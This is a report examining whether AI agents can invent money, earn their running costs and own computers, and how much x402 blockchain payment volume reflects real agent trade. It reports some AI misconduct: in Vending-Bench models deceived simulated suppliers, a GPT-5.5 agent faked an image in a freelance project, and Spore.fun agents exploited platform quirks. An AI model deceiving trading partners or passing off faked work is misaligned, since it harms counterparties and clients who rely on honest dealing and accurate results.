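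The threshold also falls if the agent can convert the token into USDC whenever a seller refuses it. Suppose every seller who takes the token also takes the existing rail. If *a* is the share that accepts the token and *c* is the cost of a conversion, the agent saves $0.003 on a share *a* of its attempts and pays *c* on a share 0.95 − *a*. It comes out ahead when

*a* > 0.95*c* ÷ (*c* + 0.003)

| Cost of converting, per purchase | Share of sellers that must accept the token |
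|---|---|
| No conversion available | 92% |
| 1 cent | 73% |
| 0.3 cents | 48% |
| 0.1 cents | 24% |
| 0.01 cents | 3% |

Cheap conversion makes a new token much easier to launch but less independent. Sellers can exchange it for dollars as soon as they receive it, so they rely on the company that provides the dollars. If that company stops converting, the threshold returns to 92 percent.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawCoin*, propose a convertible token of this kind for agents. They argue that agents spend mainly on using AI models, so a dollar balance buys more or less work as model prices change. A ClawCoin's value would follow the prices of a basket of models, and holders could redeem it from a reserve. In the researchers' own simulations, it kept the amount of work an agent could afford steadier than dollars did, as expected from its design.

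If model prices halved, a ClawCoin would lose half its value in dollars. An agent that spends only on models could still buy as much as before, but a seller who pays rent would want to convert ClawCoin to dollars quickly. University researchers designed ClawCoin for agents, and humans chose its basket and reserve rules, so it wouldn't be an example of agents creating their own money.

### Giving agents a chance to invent money

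Learning to use money doesn't require much intelligence. Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent (1989) ran the Kiyotaki–Wright economy with software agents that followed simple if-then rules about when to trade and tracked how well each rule worked. The agents learned from experience to accept a worthless token that had no storage cost, as QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents* explains. But the researchers had put the token into the economy, and it was the only one available.

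In a harder task set by Imas and Krishnan, each language-model agent started with one good, wanted another, and could take one action per round. With barter alone, fewer than half the trades succeeded once there were eight to 12 agents. A central planner helped only slightly. Imas and Krishnan then let agents issue IOUs that could in principle have circulated as money, but the IOUs never became a common currency. When the experimenters supplied an exchange with bids and offers, every agent got the good it wanted.

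The IOUs may have failed because there were too many kinds. If eight agents can each issue their own, there are eight possible currencies and no obvious reason to settle on one. Marimon and colleagues' agents never had to make that choice. Stronger models might agree on a currency more easily, particularly if they could discuss it first, but Imas and Krishnan's result suggests that understanding money isn't enough.

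Even when agents have money, they may hardly use it. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 agents in a simulated Nepali town with wages, a fixed accounting system and 762 businesses. They gave 20 agents a windfall of 5,000 rupees each. Nearly two simulated weeks later, those agents still held 96.7 percent of the money. People typically spend between a fifth and a half of a windfall.

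Prices barely moved either. When the researchers raised the arrival rate of tourists twelvefold, business revenue rose 4.6 times, but wages stayed almost flat and agents changed only about 0.3 percent of menu prices. Agents could set prices at any time but did so only about 18 times in roughly 28,000 actions. They ran on fairly small open models, and replacing one model with another changed every measured result, so leading models might behave quite differently. Still, the experiment shows that supplying money and a price-setting tool does not guarantee a working market.

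### Six agents competing for work

*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) reports the most carefully controlled test so far of economic behaviour among agents. It placed six identical agents in a simulated world for up to 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of energy and used 3 a day to stay alive, plus 0.08 for every call to its language model. Agents that ran out of energy were permanently removed. The only way to earn more was to solve one of three cybersecurity puzzles offered each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, which were awarded after software checked the answer. Agents could also send messages, transfer energy, run for office and vote. Nobody told them to trade, lend or keep promises.

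Zhang and Shang ran 24 of these worlds, half with GPT models and half with DeepSeek models. They also ran one world with no puzzles. Its agents sent 83 messages and governed a public supply of resources, but never transferred energy to one another.

In the 12 main worlds, agents made 86 transfers, averaging about 1.6 units of energy. In 34 cases the recipient could not have covered the next day's charge without the transfer, and in 30 of those the recipient survived it. Agents also made 18 loans, which the researchers counted only if a message mentioned a debt and the borrower sent energy back within a day.

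Productive work probably encourages exchange, since it gives agents something to share and a reason to keep each other alive. But the comparison is limited because only one world had no work, and two of the 12 worlds with work had no transfers either.

In half of the main worlds, the elected agent decided who received each day's puzzles. In the other half, agents held the same elections but software assigned the puzzles at random. Giving the winner this power raised inequality by 0.085, on a scale from zero to one that averages how unevenly the agents shared work and energy. If the power made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in 40. The increase was 0.122 with GPT models and 0.047 with DeepSeek models.

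Elected agents gave themselves more of the work, but their power also had benefits. Puzzles went unassigned on 2.7 fewer days, and the longest period any agent went without work was 1.5 days shorter.

Agents traded votes for work only when the winner could deliver it. In one world, a candidate promised another agent a puzzle in return for its support. The candidate won, gave all three puzzles to others and later admitted breaking the promise. Zhang and Shang checked such claims against the record of votes and assignments, so they didn't count talk alone as a deal.

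| Type of world | Worlds | Transfers | Loans | Promises of work | Votes traded for work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner assigns work | 6 | 52 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Software assigns work at random | 6 | 34 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No instruction to survive | 4 | 46 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Neutral symbols instead of political words | 4 | 47 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Energy has no consequences | 4 | 1 | 0 | 36 | 5 |

The last three types varied the worlds where the winner assigned work. Removing the instruction to survive, or the political vocabulary, left transfers about as common as before. This is some evidence that the agents were responding to their circumstances and not just to suggestive words in the prompt.

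Removing agents' need for energy to continue had a much larger effect. They could still see their balances and send energy, but they made only one transfer, compared with 41 in the four matching worlds. Yet they kept competing for office and promising each other puzzles, even though the rewards were now useless. Material need can't explain this behavior, but the models may have been imitating elections described in their training data, or training may have left them inclined to seek out tasks.

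Zhang and Shang supplied the accounts, the means of transfer, the puzzles and the elections, so the agents mostly used existing institutions rather than building their own. The agents added informal agreements, such as lending and trading votes for work, which no software enforced. They didn't need to invent money because energy already served as both their currency and their fuel.

### Taxes in Minecraft

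An earlier and larger experiment, described in *Project Sid* (2024), had the same limitation. The company Altera put groups of between ten and more than 1,000 agents into the video game Minecraft. In villages of 30 agents with a shared goal, the agents took up different roles that no one had assigned, such as farmer, guard and engineer.

In another trial, 25 agents had a constitution that taxed them 20 percent of their possessions, and they paid roughly that amount. Three further agents then campaigned against taxes, the 25 voted for amendments, and payments in one run fell to 9 percent. When other agents campaigned for taxes, payments rose. Altera had written the original tax law and supplied both the voting system and a special agent to run it. In a separate simulation of 500 agents, a joke religion spread from town to town, but the researchers had instructed 20 priest agents to convert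 others.

These agents ran on GPT-4o and were poor at navigating and building. Models have improved greatly since then, and *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports that agents can now finish the game. Altera also noted that language models learn from human writing, so they can't show how a society without any idea of money or democracy would invent them. Better models don't remove this limitation. It matters for a theory of how money began but less for predicting what agents will do, because an agent that copies a human currency and persuades others to use it has still created a currency.

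### Moltbook and its tokens

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and let people watch agents outside a laboratory. Within days, its agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism and begun inventing a secret language. They also posted an enormous number of messages about tokens.

*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) found that 62.8 percent of 2.19 million posts from the site's first two months were token operations, mostly under a standard called MBC-20. To claim tokens, an agent posted a short line of machine-readable text. A separate website read these posts and credited the agent, whose owner could then link a wallet and move the tokens to a blockchain.

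Outside developers introduced MBC-20 and owners set up their agents to take part, so agents did not create this currency, although it looks as if they did. The agents mostly claimed tokens and did little else with them, so the posts are evidence that tokens were issued, but not that agents accepted them as payment. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found the same claim posted 2,411 times under 136 agent names and described the operation as coordinated manipulation.

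It is hard to tell how much of the rest was spontaneous. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to look for human influence. Agents on Moltbook normally wake on a schedule, so one left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, while one that a person keeps prompting should not. Li classed 15.3 percent of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous, while 54.8 percent posted irregularly enough to suggest human influence. Li also traced six phenomena that had spread widely, including the religion, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

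Timing is an imperfect guide to human involvement. An agent might post irregularly because it found little to answer, and a person can write a script that posts nonsense every four hours. Li tested the method on a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Irregular posters dominated the first six hours, as Li expected. But regular posters were unusually common over the first few days, and Li's explanation, that scheduled agents came back before people did, contradicts the first finding. The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain, though other evidence also points to heavy human involvement.

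Some of that evidence concerns the instructions agents receive. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that an agent's owner writes the files that set its beliefs, personality and posting rules. Moltbook's operators also influenced agents through a checklist, which *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents regularly downloaded from the site and carried out. When the operators changed a limit or a step in the checklist, the agents' behaviour changed at once. Agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became an explicit step. More than 90 percent of agents that started discussions never returned to them.

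*MoltNet* (2026) offers more support for the idea that agents would create institutions. It followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they converged on the customs of particular communities and objected when others broke them. Shared customs are a kind of institution, and a currency depends on a shared custom of accepting it. But accepting an unfamiliar token is riskier than following a custom about how to write a post, because the agent may be left with a token nobody else will take.

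### What models say they would choose

The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Which money do AI agents prefer?* reports 9,072 answers from 36 models about which money they would choose. The prompts told each model to act as an independent economic agent and named no currency. The models chose Bitcoin in 48.3 percent of answers, stablecoins in 33.2 percent and ordinary bank money in 8.9 percent. Bitcoin's share rose to 79.1 percent for long-term savings, but for payments stablecoins led Bitcoin, 53.2 percent to 36 percent.

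The institute is an advocacy body, and it concludes on its page that agents will demand Bitcoin infrastructure. One of the study's four authors was previously policy director at a Bitcoin company, and another led a US senator's work on Bitcoin. These ties don't make the figures wrong, and the payments result doesn't especially favor Bitcoin. But the 9,072 answers come from only 28 scenarios, each put to every model nine times, so the large total is little evidence of how models would answer different questions.

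The preferences also depended on who made the model. Anthropic's models chose Bitcoin 68 percent of the time on average, while OpenAI's chose it 26 percent of the time. If one form of money were best for AI agents, models of similar ability should agree on it more closely. The gap suggests the answers partly reflect each company's training.

In 86 answers, or 3.8 percent of those about units for setting prices, models proposed units of energy or computing, such as kilowatt-hours. No model chose such units for payments or savings. The institute presents this as models inventing their own currency, but people have long proposed energy-backed money, and the models could have read about it.

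A model that names Bitcoin in reply to a question doesn't have to find a seller who accepts it, bear a fall in its price or answer to a principal who keeps accounts in dollars. When agents buy things, they mostly use whatever payment method their developer has connected. Imas and Krishnan's experiment shows how far models' stated views can differ from their conduct. In conversation, the models recognised that turning IOUs into money was the sensible thing to do, but they never did it when trading.

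## Whether agents can pay their way and obtain computers

An agent without a sponsor needs a computer to run on and an income, whether in dollars, stablecoins or a currency of its own. The *OpenLife* agents earned almost nothing in the spring of 2026, but models have since become much better at the work people pay for.

### What an agent has to earn

An agent pays its own way when, over some period such as a week,

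expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

Qu and colleagues set out this break-even condition. Inference is the cost of running the language model. Tools include paid data and other companies' software, and transaction fees are mostly blockchain charges. The last term covers model time and tool charges that the agent wastes on work it has to redo or abandon.

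According to figures that Qu and colleagues cite, the blogging agent earned about $200 in a week, and MiniMax M2.5, a cheap Chinese model, costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations. Running the model for all 168 hours of a week would therefore cost about $168, leaving about $32 of the $200 for the other four costs.

The two figures come from different systems, so they don't describe a real agent's accounts. But $32 is not much. In the server simulation by Dogariu and Pouwelse, €10,000 kept at most 33 servers running for 153 days, which is at least €14 a week for each server. One server at that price would use up about half of the $32, and a 16 percent fall in the blog's revenue would use up all of it.

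A better model wouldn't necessarily help. The agent's 2,000 posts earned about ten cents each. When Anthropic released its most capable public model on 9 November, it charged $40 per million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) of output, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At that price, ten cents buys 2,500 tokens, which is enough for a fairly long post but leaves little for planning or correcting it. An agent would need better-paid work to justify using a model like this.

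The condition also concerns expected revenue, which is an average, and an agent can run out of money even when its average revenue is high enough. Suppose the blogging agent received $800 once every four weeks instead of $200 a week. It would need about $500 in hand just to pay for the model during the three weeks without income. An agent with no credit record has to hold that money in advance, whereas a person might borrow or pay the rent late.

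### What copying does to earnings

If an agent finds a profitable business, it can copy itself, and anyone who has its code can copy it too. The copies then compete for the same customers. Suppose blogs of a certain kind earn a total of $1,000 a week from advertising, shared equally among the agents that write them, and each agent costs $200 a week to run.

| Number of agents | Revenue for each | Profit for each | Profit for all |
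|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $800 | $800 |
| 2 | $500 | $300 | $600 |
| 4 | $250 | $50 | $200 |
| 5 | $200 | $0 | $0 |
| 6 | $167 | −$33 | −$200 |

A single owner would stop at one agent, because a second would reduce total profit. But if every copy keeps its own earnings, or rivals launch the same open-source program, new agents have a reason to enter until there are five, each earning just enough to cover its costs. If the cost of running an agent halved to $100, the market would support ten agents, each still only breaking even. Cheaper models may therefore lead to more self-funding agents without increasing the profit of any of them.

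People face the same pressure, but it builds more slowly because training another accountant takes years, while copying an agent takes minutes. The example assumes fixed demand, which is too pessimistic for some kinds of work. Lower prices may attract new customers, and some copies may find a different specialism.

Freelance work offers a hint of whether agents could pay their way. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. In the job categories most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7 percent after ChatGPT's release. A freelancer's education, job history and client ratings became about 7.8 percent less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful.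 Demand also shifted towards cheaper freelancers.

These freelancers were people, and other changes in the market may have contributed. But if clients care less about who does the work, an agent will find it hard to charge more than its rivals. Copies of one agent start with identical skills, so the most obvious way for them to compete is on price.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is the most useful test of whether agents can do work that people would pay for. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) created it at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the index contains 240 projects that freelancers completed on Upwork, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and web apps. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few expensive projects raise the mean price to $632.60.

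The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human experts compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent passes if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equally good. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5 percent of projects, the figure Qu and colleagues relied on when writing in April 2026.

That figure is now out of date, because the best score has risen more than sixteenfold in about a year. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2.

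Some of this gain came from spending more on each project. The first tests allowed an agent $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety later raised the limit to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. It also gave agents better tools for operating desktop programs and added a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. These changes are reasonable, but a self-funding agent would have to pay for them.

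The pass rates allow a rough estimate of revenue, assuming clients pay in full for work that passes and nothing for work that fails.

| Agent | Pass rate | Expected revenue from a $200 project | Expected revenue from a $632.60 project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | $5 | $16 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $32 | $100 |
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $83 | $261 |

If each attempt cost $150, only Fable 5.2 would make a profit, and only on projects at the mean price, where it would make about $111. The true cost is probably lower, because the Center for AI Safety chose limits that most attempts would not reach. But an agent might do worse on expensive projects than its overall pass rate implies. The Center found that earlier models were no less likely to pass on projects that had taken people longer, which gives some reason to think that agents can do bigger jobs.

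An agent running on Fable 5.2 could therefore plausibly cover its model costs from well-paid freelance projects, which no agent could have done when Qu and colleagues wrote. But the test starts after somebody has found the client and agreed on the job. Scale Labs left out projects that needed direct contact with a client, along with physical work and work whose results take a long time to judge.

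Besides wasting model time, failures would hurt the agent's reputation. At a pass rate of 41.3 percent, nearly six in ten clients would receive work they could reject, and their reviews would discourage future clients. The agent could avoid this if it knew which work was good enough to send, but that is hard to judge. When the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it on older models, the judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human experts passed 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had faked an architectural picture with an image generator, and spotting this required opening the project's 3D model.

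Tests of ordinary office work had similar results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65 percent. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Work that is two thirds right can be very useful to an employee who finishes it, but a client who hired an agent to do the whole job may not want to pay for it.

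### Running a shop

An agent could also earn money by trading. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the AI start-up Andon Labs, an agent gets $500 and a simulated vending machine, and its score is the money it has after a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays daily fees. It must also deal with unreasonable suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

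GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 in a vending machine test, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). That is a gain of about $290 a week. The test partly accounts for the cost of the model, since the agent's instructions set a price of $100 per million output tokens, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. However, the customers are simulated, and the agent starts with a machine and a place to put it.

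Andon Labs also ran four games in which three models competed at the same location.

| Model | Final balance alone | Final balance against two rivals | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | 27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | 12% |

Competition lowered every model's earnings. The average fell by 22 percent, much less than the two thirds it would have fallen if three sellers had split a fixed market equally. Copies of a single model might lose more, because they would be more likely to stock the same goods at the same prices. Four games are too few to say much about differences between the models.

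Some of the profit came from cheating. Andon Labs found that all three models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments. A real supplier would probably stop delivering or sue, so the models might earn less outside the simulation.

Andon Labs has also had agents run real shops. On 1 April 2026 it opened Andon Market in San Francisco, managed by an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Luna had $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. It chose the goods, set the prices, interviewed job applicants and planned the staff's shifts.

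etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after about five months, the shop had taken in roughly $20,000 and had just over $60,000 of its budget left. The AI alone cost about $20,000, which would have used up all the revenue even if the goods, staff and premises had been free. Rent was $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over the same period. Luna also made some poor decisions, such as charging $48 for *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, a history book that normally sells for $25.

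The shop also had help that its accounts don't fully reflect. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed the lease, formally employed the staff and guaranteed their pay. One of its employees acted as Luna's main human contact, and software alerted the company when Luna broke its rules. When a worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna forgot its own attendance policy and acted only after Andon Labs prompted it to look for one. People at the company then reviewed and carried out the dismissal. Andon Labs also had to step in several times over employment law.

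A physical shop is a hard test for an agent because rent and wages are high and software can't do most of the work. Luna's losses are therefore better evidence about shopkeeping than about agents that sell data or code. Luna stayed in business because Andon Labs was willing to pay for the experiment, while a self-funding agent with the same losses would be running out of money.

Two other businesses run by agents provide a little more evidence. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a café in Stockholm that Andon Labs leased and handed to an agent called Mona. The article appeared soon after the opening, when people could have come out of curiosity alone, so the busy start is weak evidence of a lasting profit. Andon Labs had earlier worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which Claude ran a vending machine in Anthropic's office. Slashdot's *A Visit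 to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that another of the machines was placed at *The Wall Street Journal*, where it went bankrupt after reporters talked the agent into giving away all its stock. Customers who treat a shop as a game are not typical, but any agent with money will attract people who want to trick it out of some.

### Servers that pay their own rent

Agents with very low costs might break even more easily. Dogariu and Pouwelse's file-sharing servers, for example, have no language model to pay for. The researchers ran the same software they would use in a live network, but connected it to replicas of the Bitcoin payment network and of SporeStack, a marketplace that rents out servers for Bitcoin.

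Every 12 hours, each server compared its money with its rent. A typical server paid for another only if it could still cover its own rent for 90 days afterwards. With simulated income, the fleet started 268 servers, more than enough to replace those that expired.

Running a language model for each server at $1 an hour would add $168 a week to a rent of perhaps €14. Each member of the fleet could then cost about ten times as much, so the income that kept 40 to 80 servers running might support only four to eight agents.

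The study also doesn't establish who would pay. The servers share freely licensed videos from YouTube, where people can already watch them for free. Some users might pay to keep the videos available if YouTube removes them, but a simulation can't show how many. And although the servers manage their own money, the developers can change all of them by publishing new code, so in a live network agents would operate the servers without controlling them.

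Spore.fun, which began in 2024, tested a similar idea with real money. It runs agents that have language models, wallets and social media accounts. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) explains that the agents launch tokens to pay for their running costs and create successors. A study it cites recorded some agents surviving and others dying out under market pressure. The study also recorded agents exploiting quirks in the platform, and descendants whose behavior diverged.

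This is better evidence than a simulation could give that agents can raise money from strangers, but much weaker evidence that they can support themselves. People who buy a new token usually hope to resell it at a profit, so the income depends on a steady supply of such buyers. The money also tends to come at the launch, while the agent has bills to pay every week. If each successor launches a token too, it competes with its parent for the same buyers. Hu and Fangting describe owners collecting a surplus from agents like these but give no figures for revenue or costs, so it is hard to tell how many of the survivors passed the break-even test.

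### Renting a computer and owning one

An agent that breaks even can rent a computer fairly easily. Qu and colleagues list OpenRouter and AI/ML API among the services that accept cryptocurrency for access to language models, and some cloud services, including SporeStack and Conway Cloud, accept it for servers. At least for computing, lacking a bank account no longer prevents an agent from getting what it needs, and its main problem is finding the money each month.

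Renting also suits a business with an uncertain income. An agent can rent a larger machine for an afternoon and stop paying when the job is done. It also benefits when suppliers cut their prices, as Anthropic did when it replaced Fable 5.1 with a better model that costs 20 percent less per token. But an agent that rents depends on its suppliers to maintain access. According to Anthropic's product page, Fable 5 was temporarily unavailable. An agent that relied on it would have needed another model during the interruption and might have done worse work.

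Owning a computer would remove some of this dependence, but besides a wallet, an agent would need chips, a building to put them in, electricity, cooling and somebody to replace broken parts. Most of these involve contracts, and the other side wants a person or company it can bill and, if necessary, sue. Even Luna's small shop needed a three-year lease worth $270,000, and Andon Labs had to sign it. A company set up for an agent could also sign a lease, but the company's human directors would then have the legal power to sell the machines.

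Price is another obstacle. If a server that can run a leading open model costs $300,000, the blogging agent, which could save at most $32 a week, would need about 180 years to buy one. An agent that earned GPT-6 Astra's simulated vending profit of $290 a week would need 20 years. A freelance agent that made ten attempts a week and kept $111 from each would need a little over five years, if it had no other expenses and its competitors didn't drive down prices, and by then the server would probably be out of date.

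Several agents could pool their savings and buy the server sooner, but they would have to keep it busy. Over four years, a $300,000 server costs about $8.60 an hour, day and night, before electricity and space. An agent that needs only a dollar's worth of model time an hour would have to sell the remaining capacity to other customers, which would make it a small cloud company competing with very large ones.

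Those companies can raise far more money. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, found that global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025 and that a small number of countries, companies and deals received most of it. Not all of this money goes into computing. But a company that can finance a data centre can order chips in bulk and sign long-term power contracts, while an agent with a few thousand dollars can do neither.

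A smaller computer would cost far less, and some agents may not need anything better. Buterin runs a small model on his own computer, though he still needed Claude for a difficult task. An agent with only a small model would compete for paid work against agents that rent much stronger ones.

A decentralised computing market like the one Xu proposes is a compromise, because an agent could move from one owner's machine to another's. But the agent would still be renting, and the owners will prefer a large customer that pays more.

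An agent with a small surplus is therefore almost always better off renting computers than buying them. Agents could use much more computing if a company bought the machines and let agents decide what to run on them. The company would sign the contracts and bear any losses, and it wouldn't need each agent to cover its own costs.

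## How much agents already pay for themselves

When agents buy data or rent computers through x402, the payments normally settle on a public blockchain, where anyone can count them. *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, had counted about 138.5 million x402 payments on Base by the end of September. Most of these were probably not agents buying things they needed, so the total doesn't show that the machine economy Wen predicts is well under way.

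Even when an agent does make a payment itself, the money rarely comes from its own earnings. Grigera Naón (2026) explains in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* that a developer usually puts stablecoins in a wallet and lets the agent spend them without asking for approval of each purchase.

### What the blockchain leaves out

The Base blockchain doesn't record who controls an address, so a one-cent transfer could be an agent buying a web search, a script paying for the same weather report it fetches every hour, or a company moving money between its own wallets. The web request and the data that came back would show which it was, but neither goes on the blockchain.

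Investigators have looked for fake activity on crypto exchanges for years, mostly "wash trading", in which traders buy from themselves to make a token look popular. The usual clues are machine-like timing, identical amounts and many wallets funded from one source. Ling and colleagues point out that honest agents produce these clues too. Agents run day and night, many sellers charge a fixed price per call, and a company with 500 agents may fund all their wallets from one account.

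A better clue is where the money ends up. Suppose a company gives its agents $100 and they spend it on data. The money should now belong to the seller. If the seller's address sends the $100 back to the wallet that funded the agents, the payments have only moved money in a circle. Ling and colleagues therefore test whether value leaves the group of wallets it started in.

### 136.7 million payments on Base

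They applied this test to 280 days of activity, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. Base doesn't label x402 payments, so they took every USDC transfer that used the kind of signed authorisation x402 relies on, then kept those submitted by 30 known facilitators. This left 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each. Including transfers submitted by anyone else would have raised the total to $772 million.

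Next they traced who had funded the paying wallets and grouped wallets with the same funder, unless that funder was an exchange or similar service that sends money to thousands of unrelated customers. They then sorted the payments into three classes.

- **Fictitious:** a wallet pays itself, or the payment takes place in a group that no money ever leaves.
- **Internal:** the buyer and seller are in the same linked group, but some of the group's money goes elsewhere.
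- **Unattributed:** the seller is outside the buyer's group, or the buyer belongs to no known group.

| Class | Share of payments | Value | Share of value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.2% | $23.9 million | 54.1% | 82 cents |
| Internal | 63.8% | $7.4 million | 16.8% | 9 cents |
| Unattributed | 15.0% | $12.8 million | 29.1% | 63 cents |

Three wallets made nearly all the fictitious payments. Over two weeks in November 2025 they paid themselves 27 million times, and all three stopped within the same two seconds.

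The operator lnpay has the largest internal group. A funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and they made 31.6 million payments to one address. That address took in $415,765 and sent 98 percent of it back to the funder. The payments count as internal rather than fictitious only because the other $6,917 left the group. They aren't evidence of sales, but Ling and colleagues don't accuse lnpay of anything, since it may have real customers who pay it in some other way.

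Independent trade on Base was worth at most $20.3 million, the value of all trade not proved fictitious. The lower figure is $187,861, or about $670 a day, the amount sellers listed in Coinbase's Bazaar received in unattributed payments.

The upper figure is more than a hundred times the lower one. The lower figure leaves out sellers outside the Bazaar, but it could still be too high, because two wallets with no visible link may have the same owner. The upper figure is generous because it counts all internal payments as possible trade. Without them, it falls to $12.8 million.

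Some of the grouping could also be wrong. Fictitious and internal payments make up 85 percent of the count in the main estimate, and they would still make up 72 percent if every group identified by shared funding alone turned out to be independent.

The Bazaar is much less busy than its number of listings suggests. Its 25,163 listings for Base use only 811 payment addresses, of which 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10. The median address among the 624 had earned $3.96 in total.

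So far, the payments on Base also don't look much like a market of agents trading with one another. In such a market, many sellers would also be buyers, and popular sellers would share customers. Ling and colleagues found that money mostly flowed one way, from a set of wallets to a single address, and that most pairs among the 40 busiest sellers had no customers in common. An honest data service with its own customers would produce the same pattern, so the pattern isn't evidence of faking.

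Wallets that paid listed sellers, the most credible customers, were busiest at certain times of day, which suggests that a person often starts the work. On a scale where zero means equal activity at every hour, their typical score was 0.79, compared with 0.12 for wallets in linked groups and 0.08 for those making fictitious payments.

### Why fake payments are cheap

Someone who pays their own wallets gets the money back, and the facilitator covers the blockchain's fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that these fees total about $356,000 for all the payments counted, with a range of $96,000 to $554,000. Anyone willing to spend that much could reproduce the entire count without any customers. The operators pay even less. The $6,917 that left lnpay's group comes to about a fiftieth of a cent per payment.

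Services have a reason to want a high payment count because a public site, x402scan, ranks them by completed transactions. Rising payment numbers also make some crypto tokens easier to promote. The first big jump in x402 payments on Base, in October 2025, followed the launch of PING, a novelty token that people obtained by making small x402 payments.

If free payments encourage faking, a fee should reduce it. On 1 January 2026, Coinbase's facilitator, which handled 64 percent of the payments in the study, began charging for each one. The daily number of payments began its largest lasting fall that day, as would fit a drop in faking. But some of the largest groups of wallets also shut down that month, and Ling and colleagues couldn't separate the two causes.

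Between October and December 2025, the number of wallets making x402 payments fell from 175,234 to 46,791, while monthly payments per wallet rose from 23 to 920. If ordinary businesses had been adopting x402, the number of paying wallets should have grown.

### How many of the buyers are agents

Even trade between strangers may involve no agents. In September 2026, Hodge, who works at the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, tried to estimate the agents' share of payments on Base, Solana and Polygon. There had been 198.9 million payments since May 2025, worth $52.7 million. He removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. About half the money, $25.6 million, remained.

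Hodge then used two tests to identify which payers were agents. The looser test counts any wallet whose payments average less than a dollar and vary in size. The stricter test also requires that the pattern last for months and that the wallet either appear in an ERC-8004 agent registry or have paid more than one seller. The looser test attributes 7.5 percent of the remaining money (about $1.9 million) to agents, and the stricter test attributes 0.6 percent (about $154,000).

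Both tests assume that an agent shops around, so its payments vary, but many agents may not shop around. A company that wants predictable costs, for example, might well restrict its agent to a single supplier. Firecrawl sells web scraping at one cent per query, according to Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments*. An agent that researches sales leads using only Firecrawl would pay one cent every time, and Hodge's tests would class it as a script. Hodge acknowledges that his approach may miss such agents.

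The tests also exclude agents whose purchases average more than a dollar. But the looser test can count a simple script as an agent if the seller's prices vary. The true share could therefore lie outside Hodge's range, though it would have to be many times higher for agents to account for most of the money.

### Why published totals differ so much

Levine compares three figures for payments over the same 30 days. Bloomberg reported $24 million, using data from the x402 project's own website. The data company Allium found about $3 million on the blockchain. Artemis, another data company, removed wallets that paid themselves or passed money in circles, which left $1.6 million. CryptoRank dates Bloomberg's report to 7 March 2026.

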